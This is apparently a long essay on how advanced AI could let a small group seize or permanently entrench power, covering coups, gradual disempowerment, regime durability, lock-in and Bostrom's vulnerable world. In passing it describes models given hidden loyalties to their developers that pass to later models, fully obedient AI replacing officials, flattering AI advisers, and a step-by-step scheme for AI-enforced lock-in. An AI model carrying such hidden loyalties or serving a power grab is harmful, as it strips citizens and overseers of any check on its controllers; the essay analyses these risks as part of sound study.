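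If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler could need the support of very few people to stay in power. At the extreme, a dictator might need only the people who maintained the AI systems. They would have a great deal of bargaining power, because an engineer who understands the army's software is harder to replace than a general. The dictator might then be in more danger from them than from the public.

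Rulers may also block progress that would make their country richer if it threatens their position. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), give the example of Francis I of Austria, who opposed railways because he feared they would bring revolution. In their model, rulers who face strong competition allow progress because they would lose office if they blocked it, and securely entrenched rulers allow it because it can't hurt them. Rulers between these extremes block it. They are more likely to do so when they have more to gain from holding office, and less likely when a foreign enemy threatens the country. Russia freed its serfs and began building railways on a large scale only after losing the Crimean War.

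A technological monopoly would make holding office far more valuable and remove the foreign threat. On this reasoning, an insecure ruler would have more reason to suppress anything that might help the opposition, including wider use of AI. A ruler whom AI had made completely secure could safely let the economy grow, but would no longer have to share power to get that growth.

### Orders that nobody has to carry out

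In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain. He points out that governments have always needed people to serve as soldiers and officials, and to fund the state from their wages or what they produced. If machines could use force, run the bureaucracy and earn the revenue, people might lose their influence even though they still voted. The United States is a long way from that. Taxes on individual incomes and payrolls made up about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

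The fastest way for a few people to take over would be a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power needs many others to help or at least stand aside. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

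Davidson told Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that officials can also obstruct a president in quieter ways. They would probably question and delay a legally doubtful order to begin mass surveillance, but AI systems could have "complete obedience" built in.

Replacing officials with copies of one model also removes the variety among them. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will refuse. Ten copies of the same model would probably make the same decision, so the chance of any refusal would be about 10%, or zero if somebody had trained the model to obey.

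Real soldiers are less independent than this. Naunihal Singh studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014) and found that most soldiers tried to join whichever side they expected to win, which is why plotters hurry to capture the radio station and convince them that the coup will succeed. Soldiers' ability to refuse is therefore an unreliable protection against a coup, but plotters can never be sure in advance that it will fail.

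80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways a small group might gain control of enough AI systems. A military might train its systems to obey the head of state personally instead of the law. Developers might give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves, which the model might pass on to later models it helped build. A group that was far ahead in hacking could disable or take over the armed forces' systems. Or the group might be so far ahead in strategy and persuasion that it could talk others into giving up power.

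Armed forces have good reasons to guard against all of this, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. 80,000 Hours worries mainly that international competition would make governments deploy military AI before they had tested it properly. A state with a secure monopoly could take the time to test it, which is a point in a monopoly's favour. But the state would probably have had to race for the monopoly, and might already have automated its forces by then.

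A small group could also gain control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Companies that replace workers with AI get richer and can lobby for laws that let them replace more, while the workers lose the income and influence they would need to object. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that the checks and balances of modern states, which developed over centuries to suit human speed and abilities, might not work on an executive with a vast AI workforce.

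The speed of events could also become an excuse for giving one person more power. Davidson imagines political crises unfolding ten times faster than they do now. A cabinet that took a day to decide would then do as much harm as one that takes ten days now, so the pressure to let a single leader decide would be strong. He would prefer to give democratic institutions AI advisers and negotiators so that they could keep up.

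### How likely is control by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published in Forethought's newsletter in late November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers can make it reliably do what the people in charge of it intend.

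Someone who doubts either assumption should get a lower figure. For example, if superintelligence this century were 80% likely and developers then had a 50% chance of making it reliable, this danger would add about 9 percentage points to the overall risk.

To reach 23%, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranges given are wide, and the difference between 23% and, say, 15% or 30% is not meaningful.

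Heads of government play a part in more than half of the total. The two likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The first of these routes might not require anyone to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party's current Politburo had 24 members when the party chose it in 2022. If China gained a monopoly on superintelligence and used it to dominate the world, fewer than 25 people could control the future under China's current constitution.

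A president who captured only the American state would still not control most of the world. The leading country must therefore be more likely to lose its democracy than to both lose it and dominate everyone else. But if that country had a monopoly strong enough to control the world, the second outcome would be nearly as likely as the first, because whoever took over its government would also gain control of the rest of the world.

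### What could stop it

Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that "parchment barriers" would be enough to restrain people who wanted power. Madison proposed dividing power among people who would defend their own share of it. Ball wants a similar division for AI, so that no single group can dominate the others. He rejects the most radical decentralisation because it would let any malicious person do enormous harm.

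Courts are part of such a balance, but judges have no army and depend on officials to obey them. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order. The public was so angry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. The following July the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes, and he obeyed and soon resigned. The two refusals showed the country that something was wrong, though they didn't save the first prosecutor. An obedient AI system in the same job would have dismissed him without any public fuss.

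Federalism makes it harder to take over all of a country's government at once. American states run their own elections, and in January 2021 Georgia's secretary of state refused President Trump's request to "find" 11,780 votes. But the states would lose a contest of force with the federal government. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers. He was enforcing a court's decision, but a president defying the courts would have the same forces. Under an AI monopoly, the federal government might also decide which models the states could use.

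Rival agencies can check one another if each controls something the others need. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, kept the bombs that the air force was supposed to drop. Similarly, one agency might hold an AI model's weights while another controlled the computers and a third had to approve any use inside the country. Congress and the courts would also need AI good enough to understand what the executive's systems were doing.

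Secrecy would make oversight harder. As a senator in 1943, Truman tried to look into suspicious spending that turned out to be for the Manhattan Project. Secretary of War Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. A government that kept its best AI secret from foreign spies would probably keep it secret from most legislators too.

Private companies can refuse the government openly, which officials rarely do. As Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) recounts, Anthropic would not agree to a contract with the Pentagon unless the Pentagon promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, which would have forced major companies such as Amazon and Google to cut business ties with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and in May the dispute was still in the courts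 and in private negotiations.

The case shows that a company can resist a government, but also how much pressure the government can apply. An undersecretary of defence complained that the Pentagon had become dependent on one provider. The obvious remedy is to use several, and the Pentagon already has contracts with Anthropic's competitors.

Competition between companies therefore has mixed effects. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues that several competing developers are much less risky than one, and that models anyone can download reduce the danger further. This argument is convincing for a company that wants to take over, but less convincing for a government, which can buy from whichever company objects least. In an interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Anthropic's chief executive said that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily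 as a single company could". The estimates from Forethought's newsletter suggest that a government could do so more easily, because nobody inside the country could stop it the way it could stop a company.

AI might help citizens too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that it has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps people to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims and compare them with their earlier statements. These benefits depend on citizens having AI that their government doesn't control. If one state had the only advanced AI and the executive decided who could use it, the opposition would have to rely on weaker models or on ones that the executive could monitor and switch off.

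AI agents could still be designed to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues recommend in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Such a system could be more dependable than a human official because it has no career or family to threaten. A model that refused unlawful orders 99% of the time would be far better protection than the ten officials above, who would each refuse 10% of the time.

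But somebody has to decide what is lawful. A president can often find a lawyer who approves an order, declare an emergency or persuade a friendly legislature to change the law. A general might also worry that the system would misunderstand a lawful order during a war. The greatest weakness of refusal is that the people who train the model can retrain it. An aspiring dictator would have to win over many soldiers, but could alter every copy of a model with a single change. Refusal would be a much stronger safeguard if several bodies, including some that the executive did not appoint, had to agree to any change to the model.

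### Who would really hold the monopoly?

In an autocracy, the ruler or ruling party would hold the monopoly from the start. With AI, they would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, and they would have little reason to create new checks on themselves.

A democracy would start out better protected. Its first powerful AI would still depend on thousands of engineers, builders and suppliers, most government revenue would still come from taxes on people's pay, and soldiers would still be human. Many people could therefore refuse to help a president who tried to take personal control. This protection would weaken as AI replaced these people, even if the constitution did not change. Without new safeguards, the most likely outcome seems to be that the executive and its main suppliers gain real control of the technology, while the legislature and courts keep only formal authority over it.

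The legislature would have the most influence before the executive had automated the armed forces and the police. It could then still make the executive divide control of the systems and accept outside inspection, because people would be enforcing its laws, and the executive could not switch them off or retrain them as it could machines. Once the executive had forces that obeyed it alone, the legislature could still pass such laws but would have nobody to enforce them.

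## Could such a state's rule last indefinitely?

Half of the autocratic regimes since the Second World War lasted no more than about 14 years. A state that dominated the world would not have to fear foreign armies, but most autocrats who lose power by force lose it to their own colleagues. To rule indefinitely, the state would still have to prevent coups, revolts and changes of mind among its leaders. Advanced AI might make all of these rare, but it is much harder to say whether they could become rare enough for the state to last thousands of years.

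### How regimes have ended

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as a set of rules, often unwritten, about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and the regime continued. Another autocracy replaced the regime in more than half of the breakdowns.

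How long autocracy lasts depends on what one measures:

| What lasts | Typical length |
|---|---|
| One ruler's time in office | About 7 years |
| One autocratic regime | 14 years |
| Unbroken autocracy of any kind | 23 to 28 years, depending on the data used |

The last row matters most to people living under autocracy. Control of a global monopoly could likewise pass from one clique to another many times without the rest of the world regaining its freedom.

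Monarchies were the most durable regimes, with about a 2% chance of ending in any given year, and military regimes were the least durable, with about a 13% chance.

In the past, the main threat to dictators came from inside their own regimes. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik, roughly two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those, while foreign intervention removed only about 5%. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies and colonies, and coups were again the most common ending. Breakdowns were more likely in poor countries, after slow or negative growth, and where a government mixed democratic and autocratic features. The link with poverty was weaker in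 comparisons of each country only with its own past.

A global monopoly would remove some causes of collapse and leave others:

| Cause | Example | Effect of a global monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat abroad | Argentina's junta gave up power after losing the Falklands War of 1982 | Removes it |
| Richer neighbours | East Germans watched West German television for decades before 1989 | Removes it if no country stays independent |
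| Coup | Portuguese officers overthrew a long dictatorship in 1974 | Leaves it, and makes power more worth seizing |
| Succession | Yugoslavia broke up about a decade after Tito's death | Leaves it while rulers still die |
| Revolt | Tunisia's president fled in 2011 after weeks of protests | Leaves the grievances, but ends foreign help for rebels |
| Elite defection | Romania's army changed sides in December 1989 | Leaves it while rulers still need an elite |
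| Economic failure | Suharto of Indonesia resigned during the financial crisis of 1998 | Leaves it, but nobody can point to a better-run country |

Svolik's 5% figure for leaders removed by foreign intervention understates the influence of outsiders, because they can bring down a government without invading. In 1989 Hungary let thousands of East Germans cross into Austria, and the Soviet Union did not send troops to save the East German government. If one state dominated the world, people would have no free country to escape to.

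A world dictator would have nowhere to flee either, so he would have more reason than other dictators to hold on to power by any means. Geddes and colleagues call a dictatorship personalist when neither a party nor the army can restrain the dictator. Of the personalist dictators who lost office, 69% faced exile, prison or death.

### The arithmetic of duration

If a regime has the same chance r of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving n years is

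(1 − r)ⁿ

Small differences in r have very large effects over time:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Regimes left after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

The first row is close to the historical record. If 5% of regimes fell each year, half would be gone within 14 years, which is what Geddes and colleagues found.

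Removing foreign threats would make little difference. If they accounted for a fifth of the 5% yearly risk, removing them would lower it to 4%, and 1.7% of regimes would reach their hundredth year instead of 0.6%. To have a good chance of lasting a century, a world-dominating state would also have to cut the risks from its own people and officials to about a tenth of their usual level.

A constant yearly risk of collapse, however small, will eventually end a regime. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if that risk falls fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

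The philosopher William MacAskill suggests how such a state's rule might last indefinitely in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer periods of security are not enough by themselves to make a government's rule last indefinitely. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, 10% in the next 20, and 10% in each later period, with every period twice as long as the one before. The yearly risk keeps falling, but the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving 20. If the government also halves the risk per period, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the risks add up to 20%, and it has about an 81% chance of never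 losing power. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, points out that no government could survive the end of the universe.

Nobody knows how likely such a state would be to lose power in a given year, because none has ever existed. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is practically zero, the state has about a 10% chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost all of it from the second possibility. The record of ordinary dictatorships is therefore a good guide to a monopoly's first few decades, but its survival over the very long run depends on whether near-perfect security is possible.

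### The case for lock-in

Lock-in means that institutions or values become practically impossible to change for a very long time. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan made an early case that this could happen under a dictatorship.

Caplan noticed that ordinary people had not overthrown the major totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders lost their predecessors' zeal. In a 2005 Econlib preview of the chapter, Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime lasts if it can solve the problem of succession. But to avoid falling behind freer rivals, a regime has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn demoralises them. A world government would not face this pressure because it would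 have no rivals.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he raised the estimate to 25% if the number of countries falls to one and lowered it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. These are guesses, but they show how much his worry depended on independent countries disappearing.

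Kendall-Taylor concludes in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office usually leaves the system in place. Good Authority reports that coups took place in 6% of cases in the year a dictator died in office, compared with 32% when dictators left in other ways. Part of the reason may be that dictators who die in office probably had strong regimes to begin with.

This is compatible with Caplan's argument, because a party can stay in power and still change how it rules. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was starting to open up the economy. Both Communist parties stayed in power, but people's lives became much less terrible.

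AI might prevent even this kind of change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a sufficiently powerful group could use AGI to preserve almost any set of goals and pursue them for millions of years or more. MacAskill summarises how it might work:

1. The rulers write down the rules they want to keep, and train an AI system whose goal is to enforce them.
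2. They give the system control of the police and the armed forces, including the power to stop anyone from building AI that does not follow the rules.
3. They store copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Because AI systems may change as they learn, they regularly start up the original version and have it check the later ones.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

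Digital storage makes accidental change very unlikely, and protects rules far better than a book of laws that people copy and interpret. Suppose that each copy of the rules has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and that every year the system compares five copies and corrects any that differ from the majority. Three or more copies would be corrupted in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, a majority would be corrupted about once in two billion years.

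Rulers might not have to die, either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future rulers might also design their subjects. Most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents or governments might one day choose children's preferences too. Such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it.

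New inventions, which have often upset old regimes, might also stop coming. MacAskill expects that a civilisation could eventually discover nearly everything, after which no new weapon or medium would surprise its rulers. Bostrom also thinks a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control became good enough to stop internal challengers.

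Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the argument for it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky counted it among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it too is about what would be technically possible for rulers with advanced AI, and doesn't show that real rulers would manage it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, gives the risk lower priority than some other dangers because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, beginning with dominance over much of the world. That is a good reason to think lock-in unlikely today, but a weaker one once a state has a global monopoly, since it has then taken the first step.

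### Size, information and stagnation

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a universal monarchy, one that had absorbed every other state, could not last. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

The Roman Empire partly illustrates how such a state could become unstable from within. Between 235 and 284 it had more than 20 emperors, and soldiers or rivals killed most of them. Frontier armies kept proclaiming their own commanders emperor. But Persian and Germanic attacks also contributed to the instability, and a world state would have no foreign enemies.

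Kant wrote when a letter from London to Calcutta took about half a year. A modern government can send an order to the other side of the world in less than a second, and one with enough AI would not need distant governors who might rebel. His objection is much weaker on Earth now, but it would apply again if people settled other stars. The nearest is more than four light years away, so a message and its reply would take over eight years. MacAskill thinks that star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the government on Earth could never recapture one that broke away. It could try to prevent breakaways by sending loyal AI with the first settlers. Distance threatens the government's values less than its control, because colonies might keep those values long after they stopped taking orders.

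Dictators are often badly informed because people are afraid to tell them the truth. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The government took grain on the basis of these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Satellites and sensors could have shown that the granaries were empty, but they would be less useful for finding out what frightened people think. A ruler who punished unwelcome advice might also end up with AI advisers trained to flatter. Still, the Communist Party survived the famine, so even disastrously poor information does not necessarily end a dictatorship.

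A world government could also stagnate for lack of rivals. Some historians think Europe grew rich partly because its states competed. When the king of Portugal turned down Christopher Columbus, Columbus could go to Spain. When the Chinese court stopped its ocean voyages in the 1430s, there was no rival Chinese state to continue them. A similar mistake by a world government could hold back all of humanity, because no other state could pursue what it had rejected.

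It might survive the mistake, though, because stagnation endangers a government mainly when somebody else is moving ahead. The Tokugawa shoguns, whose regime Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, kept most foreigners out of Japan for over two centuries. Their rule ended in 1868, 15 years after the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Without America or Europe, their rule might have lasted much longer.

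Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to fall after slow growth, but this is not strong evidence that a stagnant world state would fall. People in the countries they studied could nearly always compare their country with its neighbours, and a sudden slump probably angers people more than an economy that has never grown in their lifetimes. A stagnant world would still be less able to deal with a new disease or the exhaustion of a vital resource. If such a disaster brought down the government, no healthy country would be left to help with the recovery.

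### Quarrels at the top and changes in the machines

Longer lives for rulers might make coups more tempting. An ambitious deputy can wait to succeed an 80-year-old dictator, but has no legal way to take power from one who will never die. Immortality would solve the problem of succession, but deputies would lose the hope of succeeding the ruler, which is one of their main reasons to stay loyal.

Even rulers who had replaced their generals with AI systems could quarrel over what the systems should do. The most dangerous time would probably be before they finished the arrangement, when several people still had enough access to change it and each knew that the final version might exclude them forever. A group that expected this might agree to divide power permanently, or it might start a civil war.

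Extra copies would not prevent every way the enforcing systems could fail. The calculation above holds only if the copies fail independently. If they all contain the same design flaw, five copies are no safer than one. The original AI would also have to apply its rules to situations its makers never imagined. If James Madison could be consulted today, he might remember exactly what he meant by "the press" but have no settled view on whether an AI system has a right to free speech.

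Rulers would also have to decide whether to keep the power to change their rules later. If they kept it, they could correct mistakes, but a rival who captured that power, or a successor who had lost faith in the rules, could undo everything. If they gave it up, they could not fix any errors in the original rules. Most people who seize power like to keep their options open, so many would probably keep it. Lock-in would then depend on them never changing their minds. MacAskill considers this quite possible, since dictators can avoid hearing opposing arguments, and future ones might be able to alter their own brains to make their beliefs unshakeable.

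### Would people accept it?

The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), gave a different reason to doubt that one country could rule everyone else forever. He argued that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and will fight for that recognition. As weapons become more destructive, these struggles become too damaging, and states gradually move towards common institutions. Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years.

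Wendt argued that a world empire might exist for a time but would not be stable, because the conquered peoples would go on struggling for recognition. He thought a world state would be stable only if its members had equal standing. He expected nations in such a state to keep much of their own government and culture, but to be unable to go to war with one another.

His view has some historical support. Britain and France ruled much of Africa and Asia with far better weapons than the people there had, and they lost nearly all of it within about 30 years of the Second World War. But they left largely because staying had become difficult to sustain. France had around 400,000 soldiers in Algeria in the late 1950s, most of them conscripts whose families could vote. A state with robotic soldiers would not have that problem, so its subjects could want equality as much as the Algerians did and still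 have no way to get it.

Wendt also assumes that the desire for recognition never goes away. A state that could design its citizens might remove that desire. If the state left people as they are, it would probably need to keep repressing them generation after generation, and in any generation the rulers might make a mistake or sympathize with the rebels. Treating people equally would make the state safer, because fewer of them would want to overthrow it.

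### Could free institutions last by the same means?

The method that could preserve a dictatorship could also preserve a democracy. An AI system could enforce a constitution that required fair elections and protected free speech, and could refuse to obey any president who tried to stay in office after losing. MacAskill suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal principles into the institutions that follow, its founders may have influenced the very distant future.

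Countries have already tried to make parts of their constitutions permanent. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This protects against a party that wins an election and then tries to abolish elections, but it depends on judges and officials who are willing to enforce it. AI could make enforcement more reliable. However, the Basic Law's final article allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt. An AI system would need very careful instructions to tell a free decision from a rigged one.

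The American example also shows the danger. The constitution of 1787 protected slavery and barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, even by amendment. MacAskill notes that the founders' values have survived "in modified but recognisable form", and the modifications include the abolition of slavery and votes for women. An AI that had faithfully enforced what the founders meant in 1787 might have prevented both. People today are probably making moral mistakes that their descendants will find just as obvious.

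Locking in a few limits on power would therefore be much safer than locking in a complete set of values. The constitution could forbid anyone to cancel elections, punish criticism or stop people from moving to a differently governed region, and leave almost everything else open to change. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it, which would restore some of the comparison and competition that independent countries provide. The constitution could also give some rules an expiry date, as the framers did with the slave trade clause, though for much worse reasons.

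Even this modest version would need to monitor the world's computers and be able to overpower anyone who resisted, in order to stop a would-be dictator from building a private AI army. Whoever found a way to retrain it would therefore gain the powers a dictator needs. A democracy with strong rivals might accept that risk if it feared conquest by a dictatorship that had already made its own rule permanent. A democracy with a secure monopoly would have less reason to hurry, and could renew temporary protections every few years while people learned whether permanent ones could be trusted.

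## Can the danger of a technology justify a monopoly?

A dangerous technology might be less likely to cause a catastrophe if one state held it than if many did. That could justify a monopoly if the technology were dangerous enough and its holder careful enough. But the holder might become a permanent tyranny, and a war might break out before it gained the monopoly. The danger justifies a power to stop others from causing mass destruction much better than it justifies one state's exclusive use of the technology.

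### The case for a single controller

Suppose ten states have a weapon that could devastate the world. Over some period, each has a 1% chance of using it, losing control of it or letting someone steal it. If these chances are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one state will cause a disaster, compared with 1% if only one state has the weapon.

When many people can each act alone, one of them will probably do something very unwise, such as publishing the design of a weapon, even if they all mean well. A single holder would also have no competitors to race against, so it could take its time over safety.

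Bostrom gave the most general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

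Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the students would have guessed the reason. After losing a few cities, the government might have tried to confiscate all the glass in the country.

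Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

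He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times as severe as ours | Global governance |
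| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone tries it |

The police would have to stop nearly every attacker. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, about 80 cities would still be lost. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

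Good policing in most countries might not be enough. If a single engineered virus could kill billions, one state that refused to watch its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone. Some type 1 dangers would therefore require global governance as well. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. He doubts the world could safely wait for the emergency before preparing, because treaties can take decades and there might be only hours or days of warning.

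### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

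Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. With μ at 1, the risk of disaster is:

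| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the second team. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead takes a 40% risk of disaster, one that is 0.2 ahead takes an 80% risk, and one that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk.

The race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

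Adding competitors can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The model leaves out much that matters for a monopoly. The only drawback of safety precautions in the model is that they slow a team down, so a team with no competitors would never cut them. A real monopolist might cut them to save money or meet a political deadline. The losers in the model also can't attack the leader or steal its work, and nobody learns from smaller accidents. The model is good evidence that rivalry can make sensible people reckless, but its percentages are not forecasts.

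"Racing to the Precipice" also gives little support to a state that wants to become the monopolist by winning the race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, all of which make the race less intense. A state that announces it will win and then control everyone else makes losing much worse for its rivals, which raises e, the model's measure of enmity between teams.

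### How likely is a black ball?

Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, but Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

Some critics object to the urn metaphor. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers independent random draws an unrealistic picture of progress. Inventions affect one another, so a new vaccine or better protective equipment might turn a black ball grey. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly agrees. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this would be enough where destruction has a lasting advantage over defence. A public map of the most dangerous inventions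 would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to cause harm.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer making society more resilient to keeping AI from spreading. They argue that restricting its spread is fragile because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the whole policy. They would rather pay people to find software flaws, help hospitals and power grids defend themselves, and screen orders for synthetic biology, because these measures work no matter who has the technology. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and that these tools became a core part of cyberdefence while being free to anyone.

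This is a good argument about cyberattacks, because a company can repair its software and restore its data. It is less reassuring about a virus that could kill billions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience.

### A careless or captured controller

A single holder may have fewer accidents, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism, highlights his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. A monopolist that became totalitarian might therefore respond forcefully to dangers it recognised but fail to foresee others.

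Experts can be badly wrong even without political pressure. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated that the hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would be inert contributed to the explosion. If a technology could destroy the planet through a hidden danger of that kind, it would not matter how many states had it.

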